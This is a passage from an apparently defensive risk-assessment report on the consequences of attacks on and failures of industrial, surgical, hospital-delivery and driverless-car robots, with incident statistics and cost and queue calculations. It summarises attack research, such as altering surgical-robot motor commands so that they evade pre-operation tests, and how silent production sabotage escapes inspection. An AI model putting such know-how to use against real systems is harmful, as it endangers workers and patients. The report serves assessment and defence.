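| Line stopped | 13 days | 18,720 not made | €9,360,000 |

The silent fault costs 24,000 euros an hour and the stoppage costs 30,000, so the fault is more expensive in the example only because it lasts three times as long. With these figures, the fault costs no more than the stoppage if the factory finds it within ten hours. A 13-day stoppage of a line that runs around the clock would cost far more than either, and a silent fault would have to run for more than 16 days to match it. The most useful number for an assessor is therefore the time between the first bad unit and when somebody notices the fault.

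How long an attack goes unnoticed depends partly on the attacker's motive. A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid, but someone who wants to harm a competitor's reputation has reason to keep the defects small. Shah (2019), in *Security Landscape for Robotics*, notes that people can easily miss a loss of accuracy unless they watch the robot closely, and that it is hard to tell whether the machine or a person caused it. Staff may spend the first day adjusting the robot and blaming coworkers before they suspect an attack.

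The example leaves out several costs. If the line also has to stop for eight hours while engineers look for the cause, the silent fault costs 816,000 euros. If the units have left the factory, the company has to recall them. Some defects can't be priced this way. Quarta and colleagues point out that a small change in how a robot welds a car body could weaken the body, possibly with fatal results for the people in the car. However, a factory with spare capacity can make up some of the output lost in a stoppage by working on Saturday.

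The cost of a stoppage also depends on the factory's profit margin. Quarta and colleagues quote a FANUC vice president who put unplanned downtime at up to $20,000 a minute in lost profit. The hypothetical line loses 500 euros a minute. A factory like it that used the larger figure would probably overestimate its losses from stoppages and spend too little on finding defects.

Whether a quality check would catch the manipulation depends partly on how often staff measure units. If every unit is bad, measuring one an hour exposes the fault after about 60 units, or 24,000 euros. If the attacker spoils only one unit in twenty, at random, each hourly measurement has a 5% chance of landing on a bad one, and the chance of missing the fault for 24 hours is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. A camera or gauge that checks every unit would catch both patterns if it can detect an error that small.

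A pass/fail inspection can also miss a change. Suppose a bracket may sit up to 3 mm from its intended position and the robot normally places it within 0.2 mm. If someone shifts the robot's placement by 1.8 mm, every unit still passes. A chart of the same measurements would show a jump on the first day, and an engineer could investigate before the error grew. Measuring position is not enough for welds, which can look right but be weak, so the factory also has to test some by pulling them apart.

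The measurement has to come from something the intruder cannot alter. After a compromise, the robot controller's report of where the arm went is poor evidence, because the computer that produced the report also moved the arm. A separate gauge is better, but it needs checking too. Shah explains that a sensor's accuracy depends on a chain of calibrations, each against a more accurate reference, and that an error in one reference affects everything calibrated from it. A factory can check its gauge each shift against a part of known size kept in a locked cabinet. If the gauge measures that part correctly but shows that new units are the wrong size, the problem lies in production.

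Comparing settings with the approved copies, as for a safety controller, would have exposed the change in the 2017 experiment before the robot made its first bad unit, as long as the comparison did not rely on the compromised controller. This check would miss a clamp that somebody had moved by hand, but measuring the product would catch it.

Good records reduce the cost of a recall. If the factory knows which robot made each unit and when the last reliable measurement took place, it can recall two hours' work instead of a day's. Kaspersky warns that a cyber incident can invalidate these records. The factory should keep them on a system that neither the robots' controllers nor the office network can overwrite. Otherwise, it may have to inspect all its stock.

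In a warehouse, the nearest equivalent to a defective product is a parcel with the wrong contents. A robot that brings the wrong shelf to a packer can cause hundreds of these errors in a shift. Weighing each parcel catches many of them, but two strengths of the same medicine may weigh the same. Scanning each item at the packing table is a stronger check if the list of expected contents comes from the order system and not from the fleet manager that sent the shelf.

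### An injured worker

Most of what is known about robot injuries comes from accidents. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest recent set, with 1,076 claims. Contact with objects or equipment caused 57.9% of them, overexertion 20.6%, and falls, slips and trips 10.6%. About 85% involved no more than a week off work. In at least 18.8% of the claims the robot had no power, so an attacker's command could not have caused the injury.

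Claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, which seems plausible, but they counted claims without knowing how many robots were in use. If Ohio's factories added robots, as factories elsewhere did, claims per robot fell by more than 51%.

Stationary and mobile robots tend to cause different serious injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers 77 accidents in severe injury reports to the US safety regulator OSHA between 2015 and 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations or fractures of the head and torso. The 23 with mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures. Layne, a researcher at the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, found 41 robot-related deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2017. A robot struck the worker in 78% of these cases, often during maintenance,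 according to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*.

Maintenance is dangerous because it brings people inside the fence, where they rely on the robot to stay still. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) analyzes 303 accident reports and attributes more than 60% of accidents to unexpected activation. The false pendant display from 2017 could lead to this kind of accident, since a technician who reads "motors off" has a reason to walk up to the arm. The emergency stop on that arm had its own wiring and should still have worked, but it would have helped only if someone reached it in time.

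The best protection is to lock off the power, an old and cheap method that software cannot undo. Before entering the robot's work area, the technician switches off the power at the main switch, padlocks the switch, keeps the key, and tries to start the robot to confirm that the power is off. An assessor should watch a real repair to see whether people do this or just trust the screen. Some jobs, such as teaching the arm a new position, need the power on. For those, the arm needs a speed limit and a hold-to-run switch that do not depend on the controller's software.

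Warehouse robots can also affect injuries without touching anybody. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that Amazon warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries than those without, but 77% more non-severe ones. The increase was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day. Robots had taken over much of the heavy lifting and walking. If the pace of work explains part of the increase, an attacker who made the fleet management software deliver shelves faster might cause more strains without any collision. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this, but a warehouse's assessment should include it.

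Taking robots away has risks too. *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, on the website of the IFR, the robot industry's trade body, links growth in robot use in European industries from 2011 to 2019 with falls of about 4.3% in the rate of fatal accidents and 3.2% in the rate of injuries. This is a correlation, but it fits the Amazon figures for severe injuries. A factory that plans to work by hand during a stoppage should count the extra lifting among the consequences, especially if its staff have not done so for years.

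Compensation costs are a poor guide to how much an injury matters. The average Ohio claim cost $7,718, about what the invented production line loses in a quarter of an hour. Claims for six workers who could never work again made up almost half of the $8.3 million total. If a factory used these costs to add injuries to its other losses, even a permanent disability would count for less than a day's stoppage. The separate limit for injuries therefore matters here too.

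The public record appears to contain no robot injuries confirmed as malicious. Ginter and colleagues would count any injury caused by a publicly known attack on a factory. But accident records are badly suited to finding such a case. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* include the death of a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024. The list has columns for the date, the industry and a short description, but none for a cyber cause. The Ohio claims describe each accident in one to three sentences. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* calls for a standard classification just to make robot injuries easier to identify.

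An investigator who learns that an arm moved unexpectedly will usually look for a worn cable or a colleague who pressed the wrong button, much as staff at the Saudi plant first mistook Triton for a mechanical fault. The absence of recorded cases is good evidence that attackers have not injured factory workers in large numbers, but much weaker evidence that they have never injured one. After any unexplained movement, a site should copy the robot's program, settings and logs before anyone resets it, because a reset may erase the only evidence of the cause.

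## Assessing consequences in hospitals

A hospital robot can harm a patient in three ways. It can move wrongly, for example by pushing an instrument too far during an operation. It can stop working while the surgeon still needs it. A service that depends on robots, such as medicine delivery, can also fail for so long that patients go without what they need. An assessor should assess each one separately, because the time available to respond ranges from a few milliseconds to several hours.

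### Wrong movements during surgery

In most robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the robot copies the movements with small instruments inside the patient. The best-known attack experiments used the Raven II, a two-armed robot built for research rather than for treating patients.

Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, placed a computer between a robot and its console and interfered with the commands sent to the robot. Their volunteers, who were engineering students, used the robot to move rubber blocks between pegs. Three of them averaged 46 seconds without interference and about 310 seconds when the computer added random delays, mostly of well under a second. Such delays might not injure a patient directly, but they could prolong an operation considerably.

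In another test, the attacking computer altered the commands, in one version completely reversing the arms' movements. All five volunteers adjusted within 1 to 1.5 seconds and finished the task. However, they knew that an attack might come, and random combinations of changes still made people drop blocks or move the arms outside the permitted area. During surgery, a second and a half of wrong movement next to an artery could be very serious.

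The attacker could also take over completely, so that the robot no longer responded to the surgeon's console. The attacker triggered the robot's emergency stop by requesting a movement that was too fast, and could keep the robot from restarting by repeating the request. The stop worked as designed, but it prevented the surgeon from using the robot.

Bonaci and colleagues found that encrypting the data between console and robot used about 3 megabytes of extra memory and had no noticeable effect on the processor. Encryption with authentication would block many of their attacks, though encrypting all the video might slow the video too much. Encryption would not help against an intruder who is already on the robot's control computer.

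Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested that case in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*. They assumed an attacker had already got into the control computer, and they changed the motor commands after the robot's software had checked them. The arms jumped a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, too fast for a surgeon to react. The malicious program could also wait until the surgeon pressed the pedal that releases the brakes, so a test before the operation might find nothing wrong.

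Surgeons advised the researchers to treat a jump of the robot arm by more than 1 mm within one or two milliseconds as unsafe. The researchers then built a detector that predicts where a command will move the arm before the motors carry it out. In two types of simulated attack, it caught 90% and almost 100% of the dangerous cases, compared with 53% and 81% for the robot's own checks. It also raised a false alarm in about 12% of the harmless cases. Stopping the robot at every alarm could therefore put patients at risk even when there is no attack.

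False alarms are still the main obstacle to detecting attacks on surgical robots. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) added artificial errors to recordings from a physical Raven II and measured the smallest error a monitoring program could detect. They set 1 mm as the largest acceptable deviation. The program could detect a sudden error of 0.14 mm in the robot's reported position, but an error that grew over about a quarter of a second had to reach 1.3 mm before the program could detect it.

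Those figures mean that the program ranked a disturbed moment as more suspicious than a normal one nine times out of ten. But when Zhang and colleagues also limited the number of false alarms, they found no error size at which the program could reliably detect any of the three kinds they tried. The program makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would interrupt the surgeon about 16 times an hour.

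For slow errors, the surgeon watching the camera picture is probably still the better safeguard. A robot working by itself lacks this safeguard and may respond to a false position report by moving the instrument to the wrong place. An assessor should therefore rate the same flaw as more serious on a robot that stitches a wound automatically than on one that a surgeon steers.

None of these experiments shows that an attacker could move the arms of a commercial surgical robot. The nearest evidence, which Alemzadeh and colleagues cite, comes from the American hospital group Essentia Health. Its researchers found that the firewalls inside some surgical robots could crash during a routine vulnerability scan and leave the robot open to unauthorised access. This supports the claim that an attacker could gain access to a commercial robot, but the claim that they could then move its arms is still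 inferred from the Raven II.

### When the robot stops during an operation

There is much more evidence about accidental failures of surgical robots. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE. Most research on these reports concerns the da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot made by Intuitive Surgical.

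An earlier study of this database, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), analysed 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, a period with over 1.7 million robotic operations in the United States. The largest recent analysis, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025), found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, for an estimated 15.9 million operations. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled 25 published studies covering 3.3 million operations. The table converts these results to events per 100,000 operations.

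| | FDA reports, 2000–2013 | FDA reports, 2015–2025 | Pooled studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 609 | 420 | – |
| Malfunctions | 462 | – | 1,000 |
| Injuries | 80 | 55 | 10, from malfunctions only |
| Deaths | 8 | 3 | – |
| Conversions | 45 | 22 | 90, from malfunctions only |

In a conversion, the team finishes the operation without the robot, either by keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments or by open surgery. The pooled studies give about four times as many conversions as the recent FDA reports, even though they count only those caused by a malfunction. Many conversions are evidently never reported to the FDA. The injury figures are higher in the FDA reports, probably because these include injuries that the robot did not cause. Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed 86 of the deaths and found that the reporters had attributed half of them to the inherent risks of surgery.

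The apparent fall in deaths from 8 to 3 per 100,000 doesn't prove that the robots became safer. Manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98% of the earlier reports, and the number of reports can change when a company changes its reporting practice or the press takes an interest, as happened in 2012 and 2013. Hsieh and Huang found a reported injury rate about 30 times as high for the da Vinci SP as for the X and Xi models, and reporting may also explain part of that difference. The SP works through a single cut and surgeons use it for a different mix of operations, so the comparison is a reason to investigate that model but doesn't measure how much more dangerous it is.

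The numbers are much smaller for other surgical robots. *The Hugo™ RAS system in gynecologic robotic surgery*, a review of a competing robot, found six conversions in about 440 operations, two of them due to a faulty console. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* that 304 of the 546 events reported to the FDA for robotic hip replacements were hardware failures. Rowe and Rowe (2026) found only 140 reports on joint-replacement robots in more than 13 years in *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*. Without the number of operations, it is impossible to tell whether so few reports reflect reliable robots or underreporting.

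These reports are useful to an assessor because they show what happens to the patient after a robot stops, and the surgical team's problem is much the same whatever the cause. The assessor can't use any of the rates to predict how often an attacker would stop a robot. In the data from 2000 to 2013, system errors and camera problems accounted for 7% of reports but 59% of conversions and 82% of operations that teams abandoned or postponed. Of the 536 reports of system errors, 330 involved a conversion, 23 an injury and one a death.

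Most teams got the patient through a sudden shutdown without a reported injury. The true proportion may be higher, since people are more likely to report a failure that hurt somebody. But an attacker who can watch the robot's state could cause a shutdown at a worse moment than when most accidental ones happen. The reports also include 1,078 cases in which instruments failed to work, or moved or switched on or off without the surgeon intending it, with 52 injuries and two deaths. These are the closest accidental equivalent to the Raven II attacks, though many involved no movement.

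A surgical team can leave converting too late. In one case described by Alemzadeh and colleagues, an electronic part failed and the robot reported an error it could not recover from. The surgeon carried on by working the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues point to poor training and troubleshooting as well as the failed part. A hospital should therefore decide before the operation how many minutes the team may spend on restarting the robot, and at which stages the team should not attempt a restart.

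The assessor can check the rest of the plan in the operating theatre. The team needs a manual release for the robot's instruments, sterile instruments for manual surgery in the room or very close, and somebody present who can finish that particular operation by hand. A hospital with four surgical robots may have enough people and instruments for only one conversion to manual surgery at a time, which is reasonable for accidents but not for an attack that stops all four. After an unexplained shutdown in one theatre, the hospital should not start robotic operations in the others until someone knows the cause.

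### Flaws in delivery robots

The Aethon TUG is a hospital delivery robot like the carts in the earlier examples. It carries medicines, meals and linen, and opens doors and calls lifts by itself. In 2022 the hospital security company Cynerio published five flaws, collectively named JekyllBot:5, in the server that controls these robots. According to Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022), hundreds of hospitals used TUGs at the time.

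A Cynerio researcher found the flaws while working for a hospital, after noticing odd network traffic from a lift. The researcher traced the traffic to the TUG server, which relied on checks in the user's web browser and accepted commands without properly verifying who had sent them. An attacker on the hospital network could exploit the worst flaw without logging in. That hospital's robots were not reachable from the internet, but Cynerio found several other hospitals whose robots were, and says it could control them from its laboratory.

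Cynerio's list of possible effects covers all three routes to harm, at least for carts:

- An attacker could steer a robot, set its speed and switch off the laser it uses to navigate, which might lead to a collision.
- An attacker could cancel deliveries, open medicine drawers or shut legitimate users out of the control system.
- An attacker could interfere with lifts and doors, which would also delay patients and staff who have nothing to do with the robots.

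Cynerio's researchers watched through the cameras of TUG hospital robots and sent the robots commands. They did not try most of the harmful actions because, they said, doing so would have been dangerous. An assessor should therefore treat remote control as demonstrated but injury as an inference. Someone would still have to test whether a TUG stops for a person after an attacker has switched off its navigation laser. Cynerio's warning about fatal outcomes goes further than its tests, and the company sells protection for hospital devices.

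Aethon fixed the flaws in version 24 of the server software. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, a security notice, says that the company checked every site for active firewalls and updated the systems, and that no known public exploits targeted the flaws. A hospital with another make of cart can still learn from the case by checking whether one server can stop all its carts and whether that server can also control the lifts.

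### Patients during cyberattacks on hospitals

Researchers do not appear to have measured what happens to patients when an attacker stops a hospital's robots. The closest evidence comes from attacks on hospital computing in general, and it is mixed. In 2019, Ghafur and colleagues compared hospital activity in normal weeks with activity during WannaCry, the ransomware attack that hit England's health service in May 2017. Admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%, but deaths did not rise.

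A larger American study, *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023), did find an increase in deaths. It matched ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 with the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. It concentrated on patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because a hospital under attack may turn ambulances away and so admit a different mix of patients. About 3 in 100 such patients normally died in hospital, compared with about 4 in 100 during an attack.

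The effects can also reach hospitals that were not attacked. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego near a hospital group disrupted by ransomware. Confirmed strokes at the two departments rose from 22 in the four weeks before the attack to 47 during it, presumably because ambulances brought patients who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The study covers one attack and has no comparison city, but the increase is large and has an obvious explanation.

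Attacks of this kind continue. In May 2025, ransomware forced Kettering Health, a hospital group in Ohio, to cancel planned operations. Other recent attacks hit suppliers. Mathur's *From supermarkets to airports* describes a 2026 attack on ChipSoft, a Dutch maker of hospital software, that disconnected patient portals and a data exchange service but left hospital staff able to use ChipSoft's main records system. In March 2026, another attack interrupted orders, production and shipments at Stryker, which makes the Mako joint-replacement robot. Stryker said the attack did not affect its connected medical products, but a hospital with a working robot could still have lacked the implants to use with it.

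A risk assessment should not use the increase from 3 to 4 deaths in 100 as the effect of losing delivery carts. Ransomware can block access to patient records, test results and scans all at once, whereas losing the carts removes only transport. The figure is more relevant if the carts share a network with the hospital's other systems, because an attack that stops the carts may then also force staff to carry paper test results around the building. The hospital would need its porters to cover the carts' deliveries and carry the results at the same time.

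### How long a ward can wait

A factory can usually clear people away from a faulty robot, but many hospital patients can't move away because they are sedated, attached to equipment or too weak to stand. Risk assessments for machines often allow for the chance that a person will step aside. This allowance should be zero for a robot that works at the bedside, such as the humanoid in the SIREN scenario. Staff also need to be able to move a robot that has stopped working away from a bed or doorway. A loaded cart with locked wheels may be too heavy for one nurse to move, so the hospital should test moving one with a full load.

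Infection control adds constraints. If a cart breaks down in an isolation room, staff can't push it into the corridor and send it back to work until somebody in protective clothing has taken out the medicine and cleaned the cart. An attacker could put a cart out of use without damaging it by sending it through an isolation ward, since the hospital would have to treat the cart and its load as contaminated. Porters who replace the carts can also carry infections from ward to ward, so isolation wards may need their own porters.

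With these constraints in mind, the hospital can work out a tolerable outage time for each kind of delivery. This is how long staff can wait for the robots to come back before they have to start delivering by hand. The safest assumption is that the carts stop just as a delivery is ready to leave:

Tolerable outage = longest safe wait − preparation − finding a porter − carrying

The next table shows this calculation for an urgent antibiotic, using invented figures. The ward's doctors would set the longest safe wait, counted from when they order the medicine, and the hospital would measure the other times.

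| Delivery | Longest safe wait | Preparation | Finding a porter | Carrying | Tolerable outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent antibiotic | 90 min | 25 min | 10 min | 15 min | 40 min |

The 40 minutes include the time it takes to notice the problem. If the pharmacy learns after half an hour that the carts have stopped, it has ten minutes left. An attacker who controls the fleet manager might also make its screen show the delivery as complete, so the ward needs a separate way to confirm what has arrived, such as a phone call for urgent doses. If the medicine is locked inside a stalled cart and the pharmacy has to prepare another dose, that takes 25 of the 40 minutes and leaves at most 15 for everything else.

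The calculation also depends on a porter being available for every urgent delivery. Suppose the twelve carts normally make 24 deliveries an hour, six of them urgent, and a porter needs 20 minutes for a round trip. Each porter can then make three deliveries an hour, so the hospital would need eight porters to replace the carts completely and two for the urgent deliveries alone. With only one, three urgent deliveries would be left over after the first hour and six after the second, and the 40-minute estimate would no longer hold. Linen and meals can wait at first, but if the outage lasts for days they also become urgent, and the hospital needs porters for the night shift as well.

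The hospital could accept blood arriving at most ten minutes late. If finding a porter takes ten minutes and the porter is no faster than the cart, the tolerable outage is zero. Staff would have to call a porter as soon as a cart stopped, without first trying to restart it. The hospital could keep a porter on standby whenever a cart carries blood for surgery, but the cart would then be unnecessary because the porter could carry the blood.

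Some wards can easily extend the time they can manage without delivery carts. If a ward keeps the first dose of its common antibiotics in a locked cupboard, a nurse can give that dose without a delivery, and the carts are needed only for the second dose, perhaps eight hours later. The pharmacy would have to keep the cupboard stocked and check the expiry dates, which is a modest amount of work for several extra hours. The cupboard helps as much when the carts stop because of a flat battery as when they stop because of an attack.

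## Assessing consequences in streets and other public spaces

An assessor of driverless cars has to count losses to strangers, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance several streets from where the cars have stopped. Most of the people the cars delay have no connection with the operator, and the police officers and firefighters who move the cars work for the city. A hospital, by contrast, can send its own porters when its carts stop.

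The best-documented case is an accident. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road. The state regulator later questioned Waymo and the city held a hearing, so both the company and the emergency services have given accounts.

### From dark traffic lights to a delayed ambulance

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Under a check that Waymo introduced early in its deployment, a car sometimes also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it may go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a power outage, but the outage produced more requests than the assistants could answer promptly.

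Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission figures that it had at first withheld as trade secrets. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the remaining cases people retrieved the car by hand. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

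The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. Robotaxis stopped over 1,500 times in total. SFCTA gives this as the number of robotaxis that stalled, but only 829 were there, and some stopped more than once.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, also on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency dispatchers. The table combines the times it gives with Waymo's and with the mayor's text messages, published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

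| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
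| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about a Waymo that is keeping a fire crew from a burning building |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the same car |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stuck cars |
| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

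Suspending the service stopped new trips, but a car stuck in a junction stayed there until an assistant answered or somebody came to move it. An assessor should therefore ask the operator how long it takes from the decision to withdraw the fleet until the last car is out of traffic. That interval matters much more than the time of the announcement.

SFMTA identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency considers these counts too low because its staff were too busy to write everything down. The number of cars that emergency crews moved is also uncertain. Waymo knew of two, while the city has records of at least four.

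The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not report whether the delay harmed the patient. A patient with a broken wrist would have had a painful wait, but one whose heart had stopped would almost certainly have died.

Emergency calls also rose by about 40% that day, from an average of 2,785 to 3,978. SFMTA says that the large majority of the calls had nothing to do with the stalled cars, although news stories often report the two together. Power cuts also prompt calls by trapping people in lifts and setting off alarms, so blaming the cars for the whole increase would greatly overstate their effect. The cars did add to dispatchers' work, because dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. An assessment that counted only blocked vehicles would leave out this lost time.

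### How the queue builds up

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is plenty if the cars need help at different times, but it could be too few if many need help at once.

Suppose 600 requests arrive in ten minutes and each takes an assistant two minutes. Seventy assistants can answer 35 requests a minute, so they clear 350 in the ten minutes and leave 250 cars waiting. The last car waits about seven minutes after that. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

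| Situation | Cleared in ten minutes | Still waiting | Further time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 assistants, two minutes per request | 350 | 250 | 7 minutes |
| 30 assistants, two minutes per request | 150 | 450 | 30 minutes |
| 70 assistants, 20 seconds per request | 600 | 0 | None |
| No connection for the ten minutes, then 70 assistants | 0 | 600 | 17 minutes |

The second row may be closer to reality than the first, since the assistants also had to serve other cities. The third is closer to a normal day. Waymo wrote in a letter to a US senator, quoted by The Verge, that these interactions typically last only seconds. At that speed, 70 assistants could easily handle 60 requests a minute. In December the requests must have come faster, taken longer to answer, or reached far fewer assistants. A company spokesperson also attributed some of the delay to the outage's effect on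 local connectivity.

If the requests in the first row keep coming at the same rate, the queue grows by 25 cars a minute. After half an hour, 750 cars are waiting and the newest request will take over 20 minutes to clear. A waiting car doesn't send a second request, so the queue can't exceed the 829 cars in the area, and the longest wait would be about 24 minutes.

A car may also be unable to move after it gets its answer. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing them could require releasing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

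Answering requests in order of arrival is a poor rule in an emergency. If one of the 250 waiting cars is blocking an ambulance, moving its request to the front of the queue would delay each of the others by about two seconds. The assistants would have to know which car it is, and in December the dispatchers who had that information were on hold. Waymo told the city's hearing that it had since created a way to prioritise urgent problems.

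Losing the connection between cars and their remote assistants changes the problem more than losing some of the assistants. In letters released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Nuro and Motional, two other developers of driverless cars, wrote that their cars bring themselves to a safe state if the connection fails. This is sensible for a single car, but if a mobile network fails across a district, every such car there may stop, including those that didn't need help. Extra assistants would make no difference.

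Outsiders can't calculate the actual queue for remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that the senator asked seven companies how often their assistants intervene and all seven refused to answer. A city needs to know how many interventions occurred in the busiest minute on record, how many assistants were free at the time, and how long each request took.

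Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can attribute dark traffic lights to the outage. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told the hearing that these cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the example, halving the requests would remove the queue just as doubling the staff would, and having fewer requests would still help if the connection failed.

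The engineering professor William Riggs made a similar argument in Waymo's defence, saying the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been free to go without the extra check. But the check presumably had a purpose, and the 7,000 crossings in December are weak evidence that the cars can do without it, because an assistant approved some of them. Even if all 7,000 had been unassisted and free of crashes, the crash rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300 crossings, at 95% confidence. Before relying on the change, an assessor should ask for test results on unassisted crossings, including some with pedestrians in the dark.

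### Safe on average, stuck all at once

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, although much of it comes from the company. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, a reduction of 82%, over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. This implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a company representative told the hearing that crashes with serious injuries were down by 88% in San Francisco.

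A fleet's average breakdown rate is a poor guide to what will happen in the next blackout. Suppose one fleet of 1,000 cars has one breakdown every day. A second fleet of the same size has no breakdowns for 999 days, and on the thousandth day all 1,000 cars stop. Both fleets average one breakdown a day. A city with ten tow trucks could easily handle the first fleet's breakdowns, but on the second fleet's bad day each truck would have to make 100 trips through streets blocked by the stopped cars.

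Waymo's 829 cars run the same software and depend on the same assistants, so for predicting a mass stoppage they provided one test, not 829 independent ones. Human drivers also fail, and some certainly made the traffic worse that evening, but each decides separately at a dark junction, and a police officer can usually wave a driver out of the way.

More miles on ordinary days will narrow the uncertainty about ordinary crashes but add almost nothing about rare, citywide failures. The injury figures would also omit the ambulance patient, because a robotaxi that blocks a road hasn't crashed into anybody. A city could accept the 82% figure and still require operators to show how they would clear the streets after an earthquake. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer, made that demand after the blackout, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over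 robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Banning the cars because of one bad evening would be a mistake if the likely result is several hundred more injury crashes.

### New triggers and old blockages

The blackout was unusually large, but driverless cars had been obstructing emergency crews for years. SFMTA says the state had evidence of more than 50 such cases in San Francisco by August 2023. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that in March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and the ambulance driver had to reverse and find another route.

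On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after San Francisco's fireworks. Some ran out of power and needed towing, though The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* lists no injuries. The repair made after the blackout could not help because the traffic lights were not the problem this time, and no remote assistant can move a car with a flat battery. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after its cars blocked flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

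An operator that fixes each cause of a stoppage after it occurs will probably keep encountering new ones. It should plan for 50 cars stopping in one district, whatever the reason. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, estimates that each stoppage takes about 20 minutes to resolve, according to GSMinfo, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. If retrieving a car by hand takes that long, one crew would need almost 17 hours to retrieve 50 cars, while ten crews could finish in under two hours if they can reach the cars. The US road safety regulator has called on makers of driverless cars to stop their vehicles obstructing emergency crews, GSMinfo reports.

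A car can also cause harm by moving when it should stand still. In 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually closed its service. This failure was the opposite of the one in the blackout, so an operator that makes its cars stop less often has to check that it hasn't made this kind of accident more likely.

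The case also shows that a regulator's response to one car can stop an entire fleet. Similarly, California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026. Hatlestad (2026) traces the ban to three cars that drove into a closed construction zone, in an opinion piece by a climate campaigner titled *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*. Waymo then left freeways across the country, according to KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). An operator should count the loss of its permit among the consequences of a serious compromise, especially if it can't quickly show which cars the intruder could have affected.

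### What an attacker could reproduce

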